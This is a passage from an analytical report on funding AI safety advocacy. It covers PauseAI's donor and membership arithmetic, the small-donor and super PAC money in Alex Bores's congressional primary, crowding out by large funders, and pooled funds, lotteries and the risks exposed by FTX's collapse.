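| Paying members of PauseAI France, 2026 | Over 100 | Up to $250 |
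| PauseAI volunteers, from the earlier plan | Over 100 | Up to $250 |
| PauseAI members, 2025 | Over 600 | Up to $42 |
| Members of its online chat server, from the earlier plan | Over 2,000 | Up to $12.50 |
| A year's volunteer applicants | About 2,400 | About $10.40 |

But not everyone who applies to volunteer would also give money. If PauseAI kept the usual 71% of its monthly donors each year, it would need 725 new ones a year, or three in every ten applicants, to stay at 2,500. If only one in ten applicants became a donor, PauseAI would gain 240 a year, and the number of donors would level off at about 830. Together they would give roughly $99,000 a year, a third of the smallest budget.

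People who have only sent an email to a politician are much less promising as donors. PauseAI's first coordinated campaign, around an AI summit in India, involved twelve chapters and produced thousands of emails to politicians in fourteen countries. At the 0.34% rate in M+R's study, 17 of every 5,000 people who sent emails would become donors.

PauseAI also has a grant from Google for $10,000 of advertising a month, although it has marched to the offices of Google's AI laboratory. At the usual advertising cost of $61 per donation, the grant would bring in about 160 donations a month. Most of those would probably be one-time gifts, and PauseAI also needs advertising to find volunteers.

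Volunteers may feel that they have already given enough. The developer who quit his job had considered donating from a well-paid job, but he thought he was unlikely to get one now that AI was replacing software developers, so he volunteered instead. If PauseAI pressed people like him for $10 a month, it could lose volunteer work worth far more than their donations.

### Chapters that raise their own money

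PauseAI France, which Da Rui and Fournes call PauseAI's first self-sustaining chapter, has more than a hundred paying members and employs its own staff. It opened ten local groups between December 2025 and June 2026. It also surveyed the public about AI, and Le Monde covered the results.

The chapter probably has income besides membership dues, unless its dues are unusually high. A hundred people paying €10 a month would bring in €12,000 a year, a little over half the gross pay of one full-time worker on the French minimum wage. To cover one employee at €40,000 a year, each would have to pay about €33 a month. Fournes also built much of the chapter without pay, and a new chapter can't count on finding someone able to work for two years without a salary.

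PauseAI UK is at an earlier stage. The global organisation paid all its costs, about £100,000 a year, but could do so only until the middle of 2026. PauseAI UK then appealed for money of its own, when it had about three months' spending left. It had raised around £13,000 over two months from individual donors and members. At that rate, it would raise £78,000 a year, more than three-quarters of what it needs. But people often give more when an organisation they like is in trouble, and it is not clear whether the £13,000 came from a few people or many.

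About 100 people take part fairly reliably in the chapter's events. Each would have to give £83 a month to cover the whole budget. If donors gave £10 a month each, the chapter would need about 830 of them, more than five times the number of PauseAI supporters at its largest protest. That protest, in London in February 2026, drew around 300 people. Roughly half came with Pull the Plug, which campaigns against AI's present harms. Pull the Plug's *About Us* says it too raises money through memberships, as well as from foundations and individual gifts.

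### PauseAI US

Before Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, Giving What We Can members gave her between about $400 and $10,000 each, which allowed her to leave her job, as she recalled in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*. These donors didn't need their gifts to be tax-deductible. Lightcone's Lightspeed programme also gave her a grant. She argued that small donations are especially useful to a political group because many charitable funders won't support one.

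By late 2024 PauseAI US needed almost $300,000 a year, nearly 90% of it for salaries. That is close to the smallest budget PauseAI proposed in 2026, and would also take about 2,500 people giving $10 a month. SFF had given PauseAI US some early grants but, to Elmore's surprise, nothing in its main round. The organisation had only enough money to last until the end of the year, so it asked the public for $150,000 to last until the middle of 2025. One supporter gave a bitcoin, then worth about $90,000. This was 60% of the goal, and as much as 750 people would give in a year at $10 a month.

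PauseAI US had three employees in mid-2026, one of whom worked on fundraising. On its Every.org donation page, it asks the public to support lobbying and volunteer groups. One donor listed there gave to an appeal for a database to manage its volunteers and supporters (PauseAI US). The organisation has lasted well past the date when its money was due to run out.

### Who says the groups are short of money?

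Vael Gates, who previously founded the grassroots group Humans in Control, writes in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that groups like these have received far too little money compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates thinks that groups short of money can become too cautious to act, and that new funding needs to arrive within weeks rather than months.

Most of the descriptions in this survey came from the groups themselves, and nobody checked them independently. Gates also advocates for this kind of work. Still, it is hard to dispute that PauseAI's total spending since 2023 is about 0.1% of what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025 alone. Whether that is too little depends on how much good the groups would do with more money, and some funders may have held back because they doubt the approach.

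Gates sees the shortage in both of the main legal forms for such groups in the United States. Donors to a 501(c)(3) charity can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the charity can lobby only within limits. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction. The lost deduction matters much less to small donors. Someone who gives $120 a year and pays tax at 22% loses about $26, while someone who gives $1 million could lose more than $300,000.

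Some other advocacy groups have much more money. ControlAI, which briefs politicians on the risk of extinction, has a budget about ten times PauseAI's, according to Fournes, which would make it around $2 million a year. He also said FLI spent $17 million in 2024. ControlAI's newsletter has about 100,000 subscribers, if a commenter on the appeal remembered correctly. Fournes argued that such groups reach more people but involve them less deeply, since somebody can subscribe to a newsletter without mentioning AI to a friend.

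Money from large donors can also make a popular movement look artificial. The news site Protos attacked the group Irreplaceable for offering $2,000 a week to people working on an "ostensibly grassroots" campaign against AI (Wise (2026), in *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*). One of the group's strategists also worked for the Center for AI Safety, which has received money from effective altruist donors. Paying organisers is normal and $2,000 a week is not an outrageous salary, but it comes to $104,000 a year, more than half of PauseAI's average annual spending worldwide.

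Small monthly payments give a group like PauseAI credibility as well as money. A chapter with 2,500 paying members can show a politician or a journalist how many people care enough to pay, and its critics will find it harder to attribute the campaign to a billionaire. A research group benefits much less in this way, because the source of its funding doesn't change whether its findings are true.

### The case for a mass movement

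PauseAI's central argument is that politicians who already agree with it have no reason to act. At its conference in the European Parliament, Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes think experts can provide the arguments and policy groups can draft the laws, while PauseAI supplies voters who will remember how their representatives responded.

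Wiblin (2026) argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that the public would probably have more influence than the AI companies if it made AI risk a high priority and governments knew this. He writes that only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence and that they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of specialised machines, so a determined American government could stop them fairly easily.

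PauseAI relies mostly on friends and local groups to turn worried people into members. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of people who had applied to join Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. The applicants all believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends taking part and previous experience of organising. This suggests that a PauseAI chapter would do better to give supporters reasons to meet than to keep sending them alarming articles.

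Fournes thinks that with ten times the resources, PauseAI would have at least an 80% chance of being able to build a large and effective movement within two years. That budget would be around $2 million a year, or nearly 17,000 people giving $10 a month. His estimate comes from a fundraising appeal, and PauseAI only recently started measuring how many people take part in its campaigns.

#### Governments can act without one

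A reader from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, supported funding PauseAI but pointed out that governments sometimes act without public pressure. The United States had just banned Fable, an Anthropic model, without any visible public campaign. Fournes accepted that his case was narrower than it might have sounded, but said a president can reverse such a ban as quickly as he imposed it. A lasting international treaty, he said, would need much wider support.

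Another reader liked PauseAI's strategy but had not donated, because the most advanced AI comes from the United States and China, and PauseAI operates in neither. He guessed, without evidence for the number, that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if American politicians proposed it as if Australian ones did. Australian volunteers replied that countries outside the rivalry could propose terms that neither side would see as surrender. That is plausible, but an American donor could reasonably share the reader's concern and prefer PauseAI US.

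#### Will the campaign keep its purpose?

A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the chapter's recruits were much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. He said the chapter still focused on extinction when it met politicians and journalists.

The chapters don't all do this consistently. A potential donor who attended the London march complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned existential risk. The same person disputed da Rui and Fournes's claim that, at the meeting afterwards, people worried about AI's present harms came round to a pause of their own accord. According to this participant, the organisers had agreed on that demand before the march, and nobody at the meeting seemed to change their mind. Donors motivated by extinction risk have reason to ask what their local chapter says in public.

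PauseAI's main safeguard is a charter that every chapter must follow. Chapters can choose their own activities but can't contradict the shared positions, and PauseAI can withdraw a chapter's right to use the name. In mid-2026 PauseAI was still setting up a way to take back a chapter's website and social media accounts. This arrangement gives donors some protection, but it gives paying members less control than they would have in a club that elected its leaders.

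Katja Grace's plan for Firebell is simpler (Grace 2026, in *Memo*). People would become members by endorsing a single statement that AI is an emergency, then spread the message however they liked. Grace expects the statement to keep the group from drifting. But Firebell would mainly ask members for their time and attention, so it would not test whether they would pay.

#### Could somebody else take it over?

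A movement can also create political pressure that a better-connected group uses for its own ends. Readers discussing PauseAI's appeal considered the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States set up to regulate railways and which critics say the railways came to control. AI companies might similarly welcome rules that kept out smaller competitors but did not restrict their own work.

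PauseAI answers that a precise demand is harder to distort than a general feeling that something must be done. If a law lets companies keep building more powerful systems, supporters can see that it is not a pause. A reader added that companies can capture a regulator whether or not a popular movement helped create it, so the danger is not a reason to do nothing. It may still be a reason to prefer quiet negotiation, which gives outsiders less to take over.

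#### Tone, reputation and donors

PauseAI tries to sound moderate. It avoids party politics, refuses to work with groups it expects to encourage violence, and distances itself from general hostility to technology. Some funders also worry that partisan campaigns will turn one side of politics against AI safety. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026) counters that a politician who takes up a popular cause benefits without harming it.

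PauseAI has had less success with prominent people. The CeSIA reader noted that an FLI statement against superintelligence had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI, and wondered whether people who wanted a pause were avoiding the organisation. Fournes blamed PauseAI's smaller budget and network. He also said that some scientists, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, kept their distance from its advocacy so that others would see them as moderates.

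The sharpest dispute was about PauseAI US. Elmore uses her X account to condemn people who work for or cooperate with AI companies, sometimes by name. One reader said she had repeatedly attacked him for attending a conference with Anthropic employees, and that PauseAI and PauseAI US had both refused his requests to oppose such attacks. He said he would never give to PauseAI US while she was there, and would not give to PauseAI while it shared the name and, in his view, disclosed too little about the two groups' early ties. PauseAI's opening note that the two were separate had not persuaded him.

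The fundraiser at PauseAI US defended Elmore's posts, writing that people who join AI companies mostly hear praise and that somebody should tell them the work is wrong. Another reader looked through her account and found much of it appealing. He wanted to donate to groups that would not soon receive a lot of money from Anthropic's newly rich employees, and he thought Elmore's attacks on the company made PauseAI US an especially good candidate.

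## Election campaigns, where the law limits each gift

American law limits how much each person can give a candidate for Congress, so one rich donor cannot replace many small ones. Inside Political Law (2025) gives the limit for 2025–26 as $3,500 per election. The primary and the general election count separately, so one person could give a candidate $7,000 in all. The same limit applied to Dustin Moskovitz as to a software engineer, and the law also forbade him to pay other people to give in their names.

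To raise $1 million, a candidate needs 143 people who give $7,000, 286 who give $3,500, or 20,000 who give $50. Payment fees matter less than they do for charities. ActBlue, the main donation website for Democratic candidates, charges about 4%, or about four cents on a one-dollar gift, compared with 33 cents at Stripe's standard rate.

The limit also reduces crowding out, because no rich donor can fill a gap in a campaign's budget the way one did for MIRI in January 2026.

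### The appeal for Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator in New York, sponsored the RAISE Act, a bill requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to follow a safety plan and report serious incidents. It became law in altered form in December 2025. On 20 October 2025, Bores announced that he was running for Congress in Manhattan. Eric Neyman, who had written about political giving for several years, posted an appeal on LessWrong the same day.

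Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance of winning and estimated how much money it would take to raise that by one percentage point:

- He put the chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%.
- He guessed that each extra vote would cost $300 in advertising, so $300,000 would buy 1,000 votes and raise the chance of winning by 1.6 points. That is about $190,000 per point.
- Early money also persuades unions and other politicians that a candidate is worth endorsing. He therefore counted a gift on the first day as 2.5 times as useful, which lowered the price to about $75,000.
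- A strong start might provoke the AI industry into spending more against Bores, so he raised the price to $85,000.

On these numbers, a $7,000 gift on the first day raised Bores's chances by about one in 1,200, and a $50 gift by one in 170,000. Neyman had little confidence in the $300 figure and thought it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

His estimate of what a victory would achieve was much shakier. He thought that wise rather than unwise decisions by the US government could lower existential risk by five percentage points. He attributed a tenth of that to Congress, guessed that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI, and doubled the result because Bores might later reach higher office, which gave a reduction of one in 5,000. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, $85,000 would save about 16,600 lives in expectation, or one for every $5. This is about a fortieth of Anna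 Salamon's "eight lives per dollar", but like her figure it depends on a guess that nobody can check, in this case how much one member would improve Congress. A guess about votes can be corrected using polls and past elections.

Neyman recommended giving the full $7,000. The campaign would refund the half meant for the general election if Bores lost the primary, which Neyman thought 80% likely. Until then, that half would make the campaign look stronger in its financial reports, at little expected cost to the donor.

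#### Why some people should not give $250

The appeal discouraged some small gifts. Political donations are public, and Neyman suspected that the Trump administration was rejecting some job applicants who had given to Democrats. He thought that for most AI safety researchers who hadn't recently given to Democrats, a $250 gift would do too little good to justify the risk to a future government career. A $7,000 gift would help Bores 28 times as much for roughly the same risk. One reader replied that hardly anybody looks up other people's donations, but another pointed out that the federal government isn't a typical employer.

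Only American citizens and permanent residents could give to Bores's campaign, which excluded the field's many supporters abroad. Some eligible donors had doubts about him. One reader was worried because Bores had called safety rules good for innovation and seemed to accept a race to build AI. This reader thought Bores might resist a ban on the most advanced systems more firmly than an average Democrat would, if the public came to want one.

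### About 1,100 named donors

Bores raised $2.2 million by the end of 2025, more than any of his rivals. Individuals gave 99.97% of it, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Fundraising in New York's 12th Congressional District*. Few of these donors could vote for him. City & State's *Only 12% of Alex Bores’ donations come from NY-12* (2026) found that almost half the money came from California. Berkeley, with about 122,000 residents, supplied 17%, slightly more than all of Manhattan. Micah Lasher, his main opponent, got 68% of his money from Manhattan.

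About $380,000 of the money Bores raised came from Berkeley, and as few as 55 people could have given that much, though a spokesperson said he was raising money from "ordinary Americans wherever he can get it".

Campaigns must name everyone whose gifts add up to more than $200. Later federal records list 1,142 such donors for Bores and a total of $2.87 million raised. Jack Schlossberg, President Kennedy's grandson, had 1,325 such donors but had raised only $2.3 million. It would have taken nearly 2,900 people giving $200 each to supply even a fifth of Bores's money. Most of Bores's money probably came from people who gave much more than that.

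Gifts from technology workers fit that pattern. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed 122 contributions to Bores from employees of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, worth about $357,000, or $2,900 each on average. Anthropic's staff made 56 of them, averaging $3,300, just under the limit for one election. Some donors may have had other reasons to support Bores, a computer scientist who used to work in the industry.

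Several readers of the LessWrong appeal wrote that they had given the maximum. The appeal's donation link included a code that let the campaign identify donors who used it, but neither Bores nor Neyman seems to have published how many did.

The appeal had advantages that most charities lack when they ask many people for money at once. Its readers already cared about AI risk, and many could spare thousands of dollars. They had a reason to give on the first day, because campaigns announce that day's total and reporters compare it with other candidates'. The legal limit on gifts also made each donor hard to replace. These advantages help a campaign that needs a few hundred people to give $3,500 each, so the appeal is little evidence that millions of people would give a dollar.

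### Large donors return through super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on an election, as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or plan its spending with them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) traces the growth of this spending to the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision. Nonprofits that don't disclose their donors can also pay for election campaigning.

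Leading the Future, a super PAC opposed to strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It made Bores its main target, and other groups then spent even more to support him.

| | For Bores | Against Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Early June 2026 | $5.5M | $4.2M |
| 17 June | Over $10M | $7.6M |
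| Whole primary | About $13M | $8.2M |

The first row is from Transformer's tracker, and the second is from *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). They also reported that Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, had pledged another $3.5 million for Bores. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two main networks of AI super PACs for the whole primary (*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Leading the Future spent $8.2 million of that, which leaves about $13 million supporting Bores, roughly four and a half times the $2.87 million that federal records showed for his own campaign.

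Super PAC money probably helps a candidate less per dollar than early gifts to the campaign. Neyman guessed that it was about a quarter as effective, partly because it doesn't show that the candidate can attract donors. On that guess, the $13 million was worth about $3.3 million in early gifts, so the roughly 1,100 named donors and the others who gave to the campaign may have done almost as much for Bores as the super PACs did.

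#### The price of a vote

All this spending made an ordinary gift less useful. In April 2026 Neyman raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning to 30%, partly because the attacks had brought Bores favourable press coverage. But Neyman now expected $3,500 to win about five votes, down from twelve, which raised the cost per vote from about $300 to $700. The campaign had raised more than he foresaw, and outside groups were spending far more, so voters were already seeing plenty of advertisements.

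Volunteers could have as much effect as donors. Neyman guessed that phoning or canvassing strangers would win a vote every five to ten hours, and that talking to people they knew in the district might win one an hour. At the faster rate, a volunteer with enough friends in Manhattan could match the effect of a $3,500 gift in an afternoon.

Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Bores lost to Lasher on 23 June. Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the $8.2 million Leading the Future spent did not keep a supporter of regulation out of the seat. The fight over AI may have pushed Lasher towards that position, in which case Bores's donors did not waste all their money, but he might have taken it anyway.

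### Who pays for the AI safety side

By October, groups and individuals who wanted stronger AI regulation had spent $48 million on the 2026 elections, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). The total includes gifts from researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research. Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million and received no new donations in the third quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

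The biggest organisation on the safety side is Public First Action, a nonprofit with its own super PACs. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, a quarter of it in the ten days around Bores's defeat, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). In April its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million, and it doesn't have to name the others (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to the wider Public First network.

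Anthropic says the nonprofit can't spend the company's money on elections. But the restriction may free other money for elections, as with reserved gifts to Lightcone.

The number of donors mattered little to two of the super PACs that backed Bores. A machine learning researcher at Anthropic gave one of them $290,000, as much as 83 people together could give Bores for the primary. The other took in $9 million, less than 3% of it from individuals, and spent about $6 million on him.

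Guardrails Alliance, which technology workers support, had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and its nonprofit by mid-October. Tomorrow Together, another new group, announced $4 million in spending. Public First gave $3 million more to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a California legislator who had long advocated AI safety laws. His campaign would need 429 donors giving the full $7,000 each to raise as much.

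Many of these donors were reacting to the other side's money. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and takes part in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving after he saw what Leading the Future was doing. He feared politicians would say nothing about AI if a rich opponent could punish them for speaking up. He gave to Democrats and Republicans who seemed willing to take the risks seriously.

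Large donors can stop giving to political groups as suddenly as they stop giving to charities. Brockman cancelled a second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because OpenAI's staff objected. Replacing that gift would take more than 7,000 people giving $3,500 each.

#### Whose money is it?

Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter rules on political money, counts Anthropic as part of the AI industry. It found that AI companies and a few individuals had given over $180 million to industry-linked political groups, and it sees all of this money as an attempt by the companies to influence the rules that will govern them. Leading the Future made a similar charge against Bores, telling reporters that Anthropic and its investors were spending millions to put him in Congress (Fortune (2026)). Bores had more than a thousand named donors of his own, but the super PACs supporting him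 had made it harder to present him as the candidate standing up to technology money.

Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. The results may have had little to do with AI, since candidates lose for many reasons and voters had other concerns.

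### Votes or researchers

None of this money pays for AI safety research. The $48 million would have supported 480 researchers for a year at the Long-Term Future Fund's usual stipend of $100,000.

Late in 2025, Neyman estimated that a donation to Bores at that time would do about 25 times as much good as one to a standard AI safety charity such as the Long-Term Future Fund. By that estimate, a $3,500 gift to the campaign would do as much good as $87,500 for research, which would cover most of a researcher's stipend for a year. The estimate depends almost entirely on his guesses about what Bores would achieve in office.

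Neyman also hoped that research would eventually benefit. A member of Congress can sometimes secure federal funding for a favoured cause, and he estimated that electing Bores would bring technical AI safety research about $50 million a year in expectation. By his estimate, $85,000 given on the first day would have been worth $500,000 a year to researchers. Bores lost, so researchers received none of this money.

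## Small donors beside large ones

A billionaire can fund a research group's entire budget, which election law prevents him from doing for a candidate. A $1,000 donation to an AI safety group may therefore lead a large donor to give that much less, leaving the group with no more money than it would have had anyway. This could happen often, since Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

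### If a project is good, why hasn't a rich funder paid for it?

Members of the effective altruism movement argued about the value of small donations in 2021, when donors had committed an estimated $46 billion to the movement's causes and were giving away only about 1% of it a year. One critic of small donations argued that if Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, had not funded a project, its full-time researchers may have found something wrong with it. If Open Philanthropy had funded the project, it had probably supplied all the money the project could use well. The critic thought someone with a promising idea should write about it where Open Philanthropy's staff would see it, instead of sending $100.

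Defenders of small donations replied that more money nearly always does some good, though gradually less per dollar as a project's budget grows. Suppose large donors have $10 billion to spend, the first $1 billion does 1,000 units of good per dollar, and the next $10 billion does 100. An extra $1 million from small donors then does 100 units per dollar. That is below the large donors' average of 190 but equal to what their last dollar did. On this view, a person with $1,000 can add to grants Open Philanthropy has already made and do about as much good per dollar as its next grant.

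Research groups don't always fit this smooth picture. A group that has hired every good applicant would have to spend its next $100,000 on someone it turned down or leave the money in the bank. The problem is smaller for the field as a whole, because another group may have a good candidate and no money. It has probably also shrunk since 2021, because researchers who experiment on AI models can often use more computing power without hiring anyone.

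### What becomes of a $1,000 gift

Suppose a research group needs another $100,000, and a large funder waits to see what other people give before deciding how much of the gap to fill. If the funder fills none of it, a $1,000 gift gives the group $1,000 more. If the funder always fills half of what remains, it pays $50,000 without the gift and $49,500 with it, so the group gains only $500. If the funder fills the whole gap, the group ends up with $100,000 either way.

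The funder keeps whatever it no longer has to pay. Call the gift G and the share of the gap that the funder fills c. Let b be the good that the funder does with the money it keeps, as a fraction of the good the group would have done with it. The real value of the gift is then:

**G × (1 − c + c × b)**

| Share of the gap the funder fills | Group gains | Funder keeps | Real value if the funder's next grant is 80% as good | Real value if the funder never spends the money |
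|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 50% | $500 | $500 | $900 | $500 |
| 100% | $0 | $1,000 | $800 | $0 |

Crowding out does little harm if the large funder soon spends the freed money on something nearly as good. The 2021 critic doubted this would happen, because large funders seemed to have enough money but too little time to judge grants. Money spent ten years later may also be worth nothing to someone who expects dangerous AI within five. But Coefficient's spending on AI has grown so steeply since 2021 that freed money is now less likely to go unspent.

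Donors who disagree with a large funder lose more when their gifts replace its money. Suppose a PauseAI supporter thinks Coefficient's other grants do only a tenth as much good per dollar as the group she supports. If Coefficient would otherwise fill that group's whole funding gap, her $1,000 frees $1,000 for those other grants, which by her estimate does as much good as giving the group $100. She has reason to look for groups that Coefficient won't support at all.

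#### A limit of one half

Small donations can also lead a large funder to give more, if it limits its share of an organisation's funding. Open Philanthropy used to say that it typically avoided supplying more than half of an organisation's money, because the organisation would then be too fragile. If it had followed this rule strictly and wanted to give more, an outside gift of $1,000 would have let it add another $1,000. With a limit of two-thirds, it could have added $2,000.

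Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, said people had made too much of its reluctance to provide more than half of a group's funding. It was nervous about doing so, but sometimes provided 95%. He thought outside gifts brought in some extra money, but less than one extra dollar for each dollar given.

Donors can rarely find out which case applies, partly because funders have a reason to be vague. Suppose Alice and Bob would each pay a charity's whole shortfall if they had to. Once Alice hears that Bob plans to pay, she can keep her money, so Bob does better to keep quiet. A foundation that wants other people to go on giving has the same reason to keep quiet.

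### Projects large funders pass over

Small donors avoid most of this problem if they pay for things that large funders won't. Very small grants are one example, because a grantmaker may need as long to judge a request for $500 as one for $50,000. If the decision takes ten hours at $100 an hour, it costs twice as much as the $500 grant. In late 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers wrote that Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants tended to be in the high hundreds of thousands of dollars or the low millions. A researcher who needs $3,000 to finish a project may do better asking someone who has worked with her.

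That person may know her abilities better than any foundation does. He may also overrate a friend, and he will find it awkward to stop paying if the work goes badly. A second opinion from someone outside the friendship would help.

Small donors can also move sooner. The fund's managers estimated that other funders, when interested at all, took between six months and two years to enter a new area. If a foundation eventually pays for the project anyway, the early donors have only helped it start sooner. That can still be valuable, since a researcher who starts in January instead of July has six more months of results.

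Politics and reputation keep large funders away from other projects. The law limits gifts to political candidates, and Good Ventures stopped supporting Lightcone for reasons that had little to do with its results. An embarrassing grant can damage a foundation's work with hundreds of other groups, while hardly anybody will notice who gave $200. But a foundation's caution is sometimes good judgement, because a project with a 90% chance of going well and a 10% chance of doing serious damage may be a bad idea whoever pays for it.

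Many groups that are short of money have already asked the large funders and been turned down. Before giving, a donor could ask the group which funders refused and why. It is encouraging if a funder refused because it doesn't make grants under $100,000, but it is a warning if the funder didn't think the method works, unless the donor understands the method well enough to disagree.

### Letting someone else choose

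Most people with $50 to give can't investigate research groups, so they need a way to pool their money and share the work of choosing which groups to fund.

#### Pooled funds

The Long-Term Future Fund pooled its donors' gifts and let part-time grantmakers, some of whom worked in AI safety, choose the grants. It accepted applications all year. More than two-thirds of the people in a typical cohort at MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, applied to the fund for money.

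The fund depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, and its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, began with a seed grant of about $1 million. Matching that would take 2,000 people giving $500 each. EA Funds, which runs the new fund, says it is open to donors of all sizes and will publish quarterly reports on its grants. It is also betting that much more philanthropic money will arrive soon, which suggests it expects the fund to grow mainly through rich new donors.

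About 2,000 people give through Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Longview also has private funds for larger donors. It sends reports on those funds only to their donors so that it can support riskier or confidential projects, which means the public can't check those grants.

A pooled fund collects money from many donors but leaves the grant decisions to a few people. If the same people at Longview advise the rich donors and choose grants for the 2,000 others, their mistakes will affect both groups' donations.

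#### Lotteries

In a donor lottery, a hundred people might each put in $1,000. One of them, drawn at random, decides which charity receives the whole $100,000. Each person has a 1% chance of directing $100,000, which is still $1,000 on average, but only the winner has to do any research. If choosing well takes 40 hours, the group spends 40 hours on it instead of 4,000.

The lottery also addresses the complaint that large gifts achieve more per dollar, because it gives each small donor a chance to make one. But the other 99 people have no say after the draw, and the winner may choose badly. The charity also gains one large supporter for one year, when it might have gained a hundred who could give again.

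#### Votes

The Effective Altruism Forum has held donation elections, in which its users vote on how to divide a pot of money among charities. PauseAI US asked for votes in one of them. Unlike a donor lottery, an election gives everyone a say, but voters have little reason to study the choices. If 1,000 people divide $50,000, each vote directs about $50. Someone who would spend a week deciding how to give away $100,000 is unlikely to spend more than a few minutes on $50.

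A vote shows which charities people know and like. That is useful for judging an advocacy group, which needs public support to succeed, but a little-known laboratory with a good idea for testing AI models would probably do badly. The matching formula that helped MIRI in 2018 is also a kind of vote, but it at least counts only people who care enough to give money.

### Would many judges make fewer mistakes?

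The best argument for having many donors is that a researcher needs only one funder to say yes. If each funder wrongly turns down a good project 30% of the time, five funders who decide independently will all reject it only about once in 400 times. And if Coefficient wrongly concludes that a whole line of research is hopeless, another funder can still support it.

Having more funders also makes bad projects more likely to be funded. If five funders decide independently and each wrongly supports a harmful project 10% of the time, the chance that at least one will support it is 41%. For most research this risk is worth accepting, because a bad project usually just wastes money. The case for accepting it is weaker for work that could speed up the development of dangerous AI.

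Large funders may also have made harmful grants. Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, and Campos and Schiff describe a long dispute about whether this sped up AI. Defenders of the grant use the crowding-out argument. They say OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, so the grant made little difference to AI progress and may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over safety. Small donors can pay for a good project that a foundation refuses, but they can't cancel a foundation's grant, so they could not have corrected this mistake, if it was one.

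#### Independent, or reading the same blog?

Having many donors improves funding decisions only if they judge projects independently. Small donors to AI safety often read the same websites and follow the same few writers, who recommended both Lightcone and AI Safety Camp. If 500 people give because one blogger told them to, their donations reflect one person's judgment. Campos and Schiff also mention the criticism that the field is close to a "monoculture", with much of its thinking shaped by LessWrong and effective altruism. Small donors recruited from the same places as large ones will tend to share their blind spots.

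#### The cost of judging technical work

A crowd can also be worse than one person at judging a research proposal. If 101 people decide independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but that falls to about 16% if each person has only a 45% chance.

The second case is plausible because AI safety research is hard to judge. According to Campos and Schiff, funders struggle to hire and keep grantmakers with advanced machine learning skills, and depend on outside experts to assess specialised proposals. Some promising approaches have at most a few dozen people working on them, so the best-qualified referees may be the applicant's colleagues. Researchers disagree about which problems matter most, and a breakthrough can make a line of work obsolete.

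Donors to AI safety also cannot easily learn from experience, because they may choose badly for ten years and never find out. An environmental group, by comparison, can count animals or measure the quality of a river.

Many donors would value two hours of their time spent reading a proposal at more than the $50 they might give. Their judgement is most valuable when they already know something a foundation doesn't, for example because they took a course, used a website or worked with the applicant. Most of them would do better to follow a specialist when the proposal is for a mathematical theory of how AI systems might reason.

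### What FTX's collapse cost

The argument for many donors became much stronger when Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022. The 2021 critic had assumed that large funders had plenty of money, but much of that money was Bankman-Fried's. Groups that had been counting on grants from his foundation lost them.

Campos and Schiff use the case to show the risk of a cause depending on a few wealthy people. In 2021, defenders of small donations had already mentioned insurance against losing a large funder as one benefit. Before the collapse, one supporter estimated that 70,000 people on average incomes, each giving a tenth of their earnings, would match the $24 billion Bankman-Fried was then expected to give. That many donors could not all have gone bankrupt at once.

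Small donors leave too, but more predictably. A group that gets its whole $1 million annual budget from one funder, with a 5% chance of that funder failing in any year, usually loses nothing, but on average it loses everything once in 20 years. If a group instead raises the same budget from 2,000 people giving $500 each, and 66% of them give again the next year (the usual rate for repeat online donors), it loses about 680 donors a year, usually between 640 and 720.

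If the second group could replace the donors it loses each year at $61 each, the cost of a donation through search advertising, it would spend about $41,000 a year, or 4% of its budget. That is close to the 5% of income the first group loses in an average year, but only the second group can budget for its loss a year ahead. The $61 is probably too low, so relying on small donors may cost more on average.

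This calculation assumes that donors leave for unrelated reasons. Many of the field's donors own cryptocurrency or work in technology. A fall in cryptocurrency prices reduced gifts to MIRI in 2018, and a crash in AI shares could affect thousands of donors at once.

### Money from AI companies' shareholders

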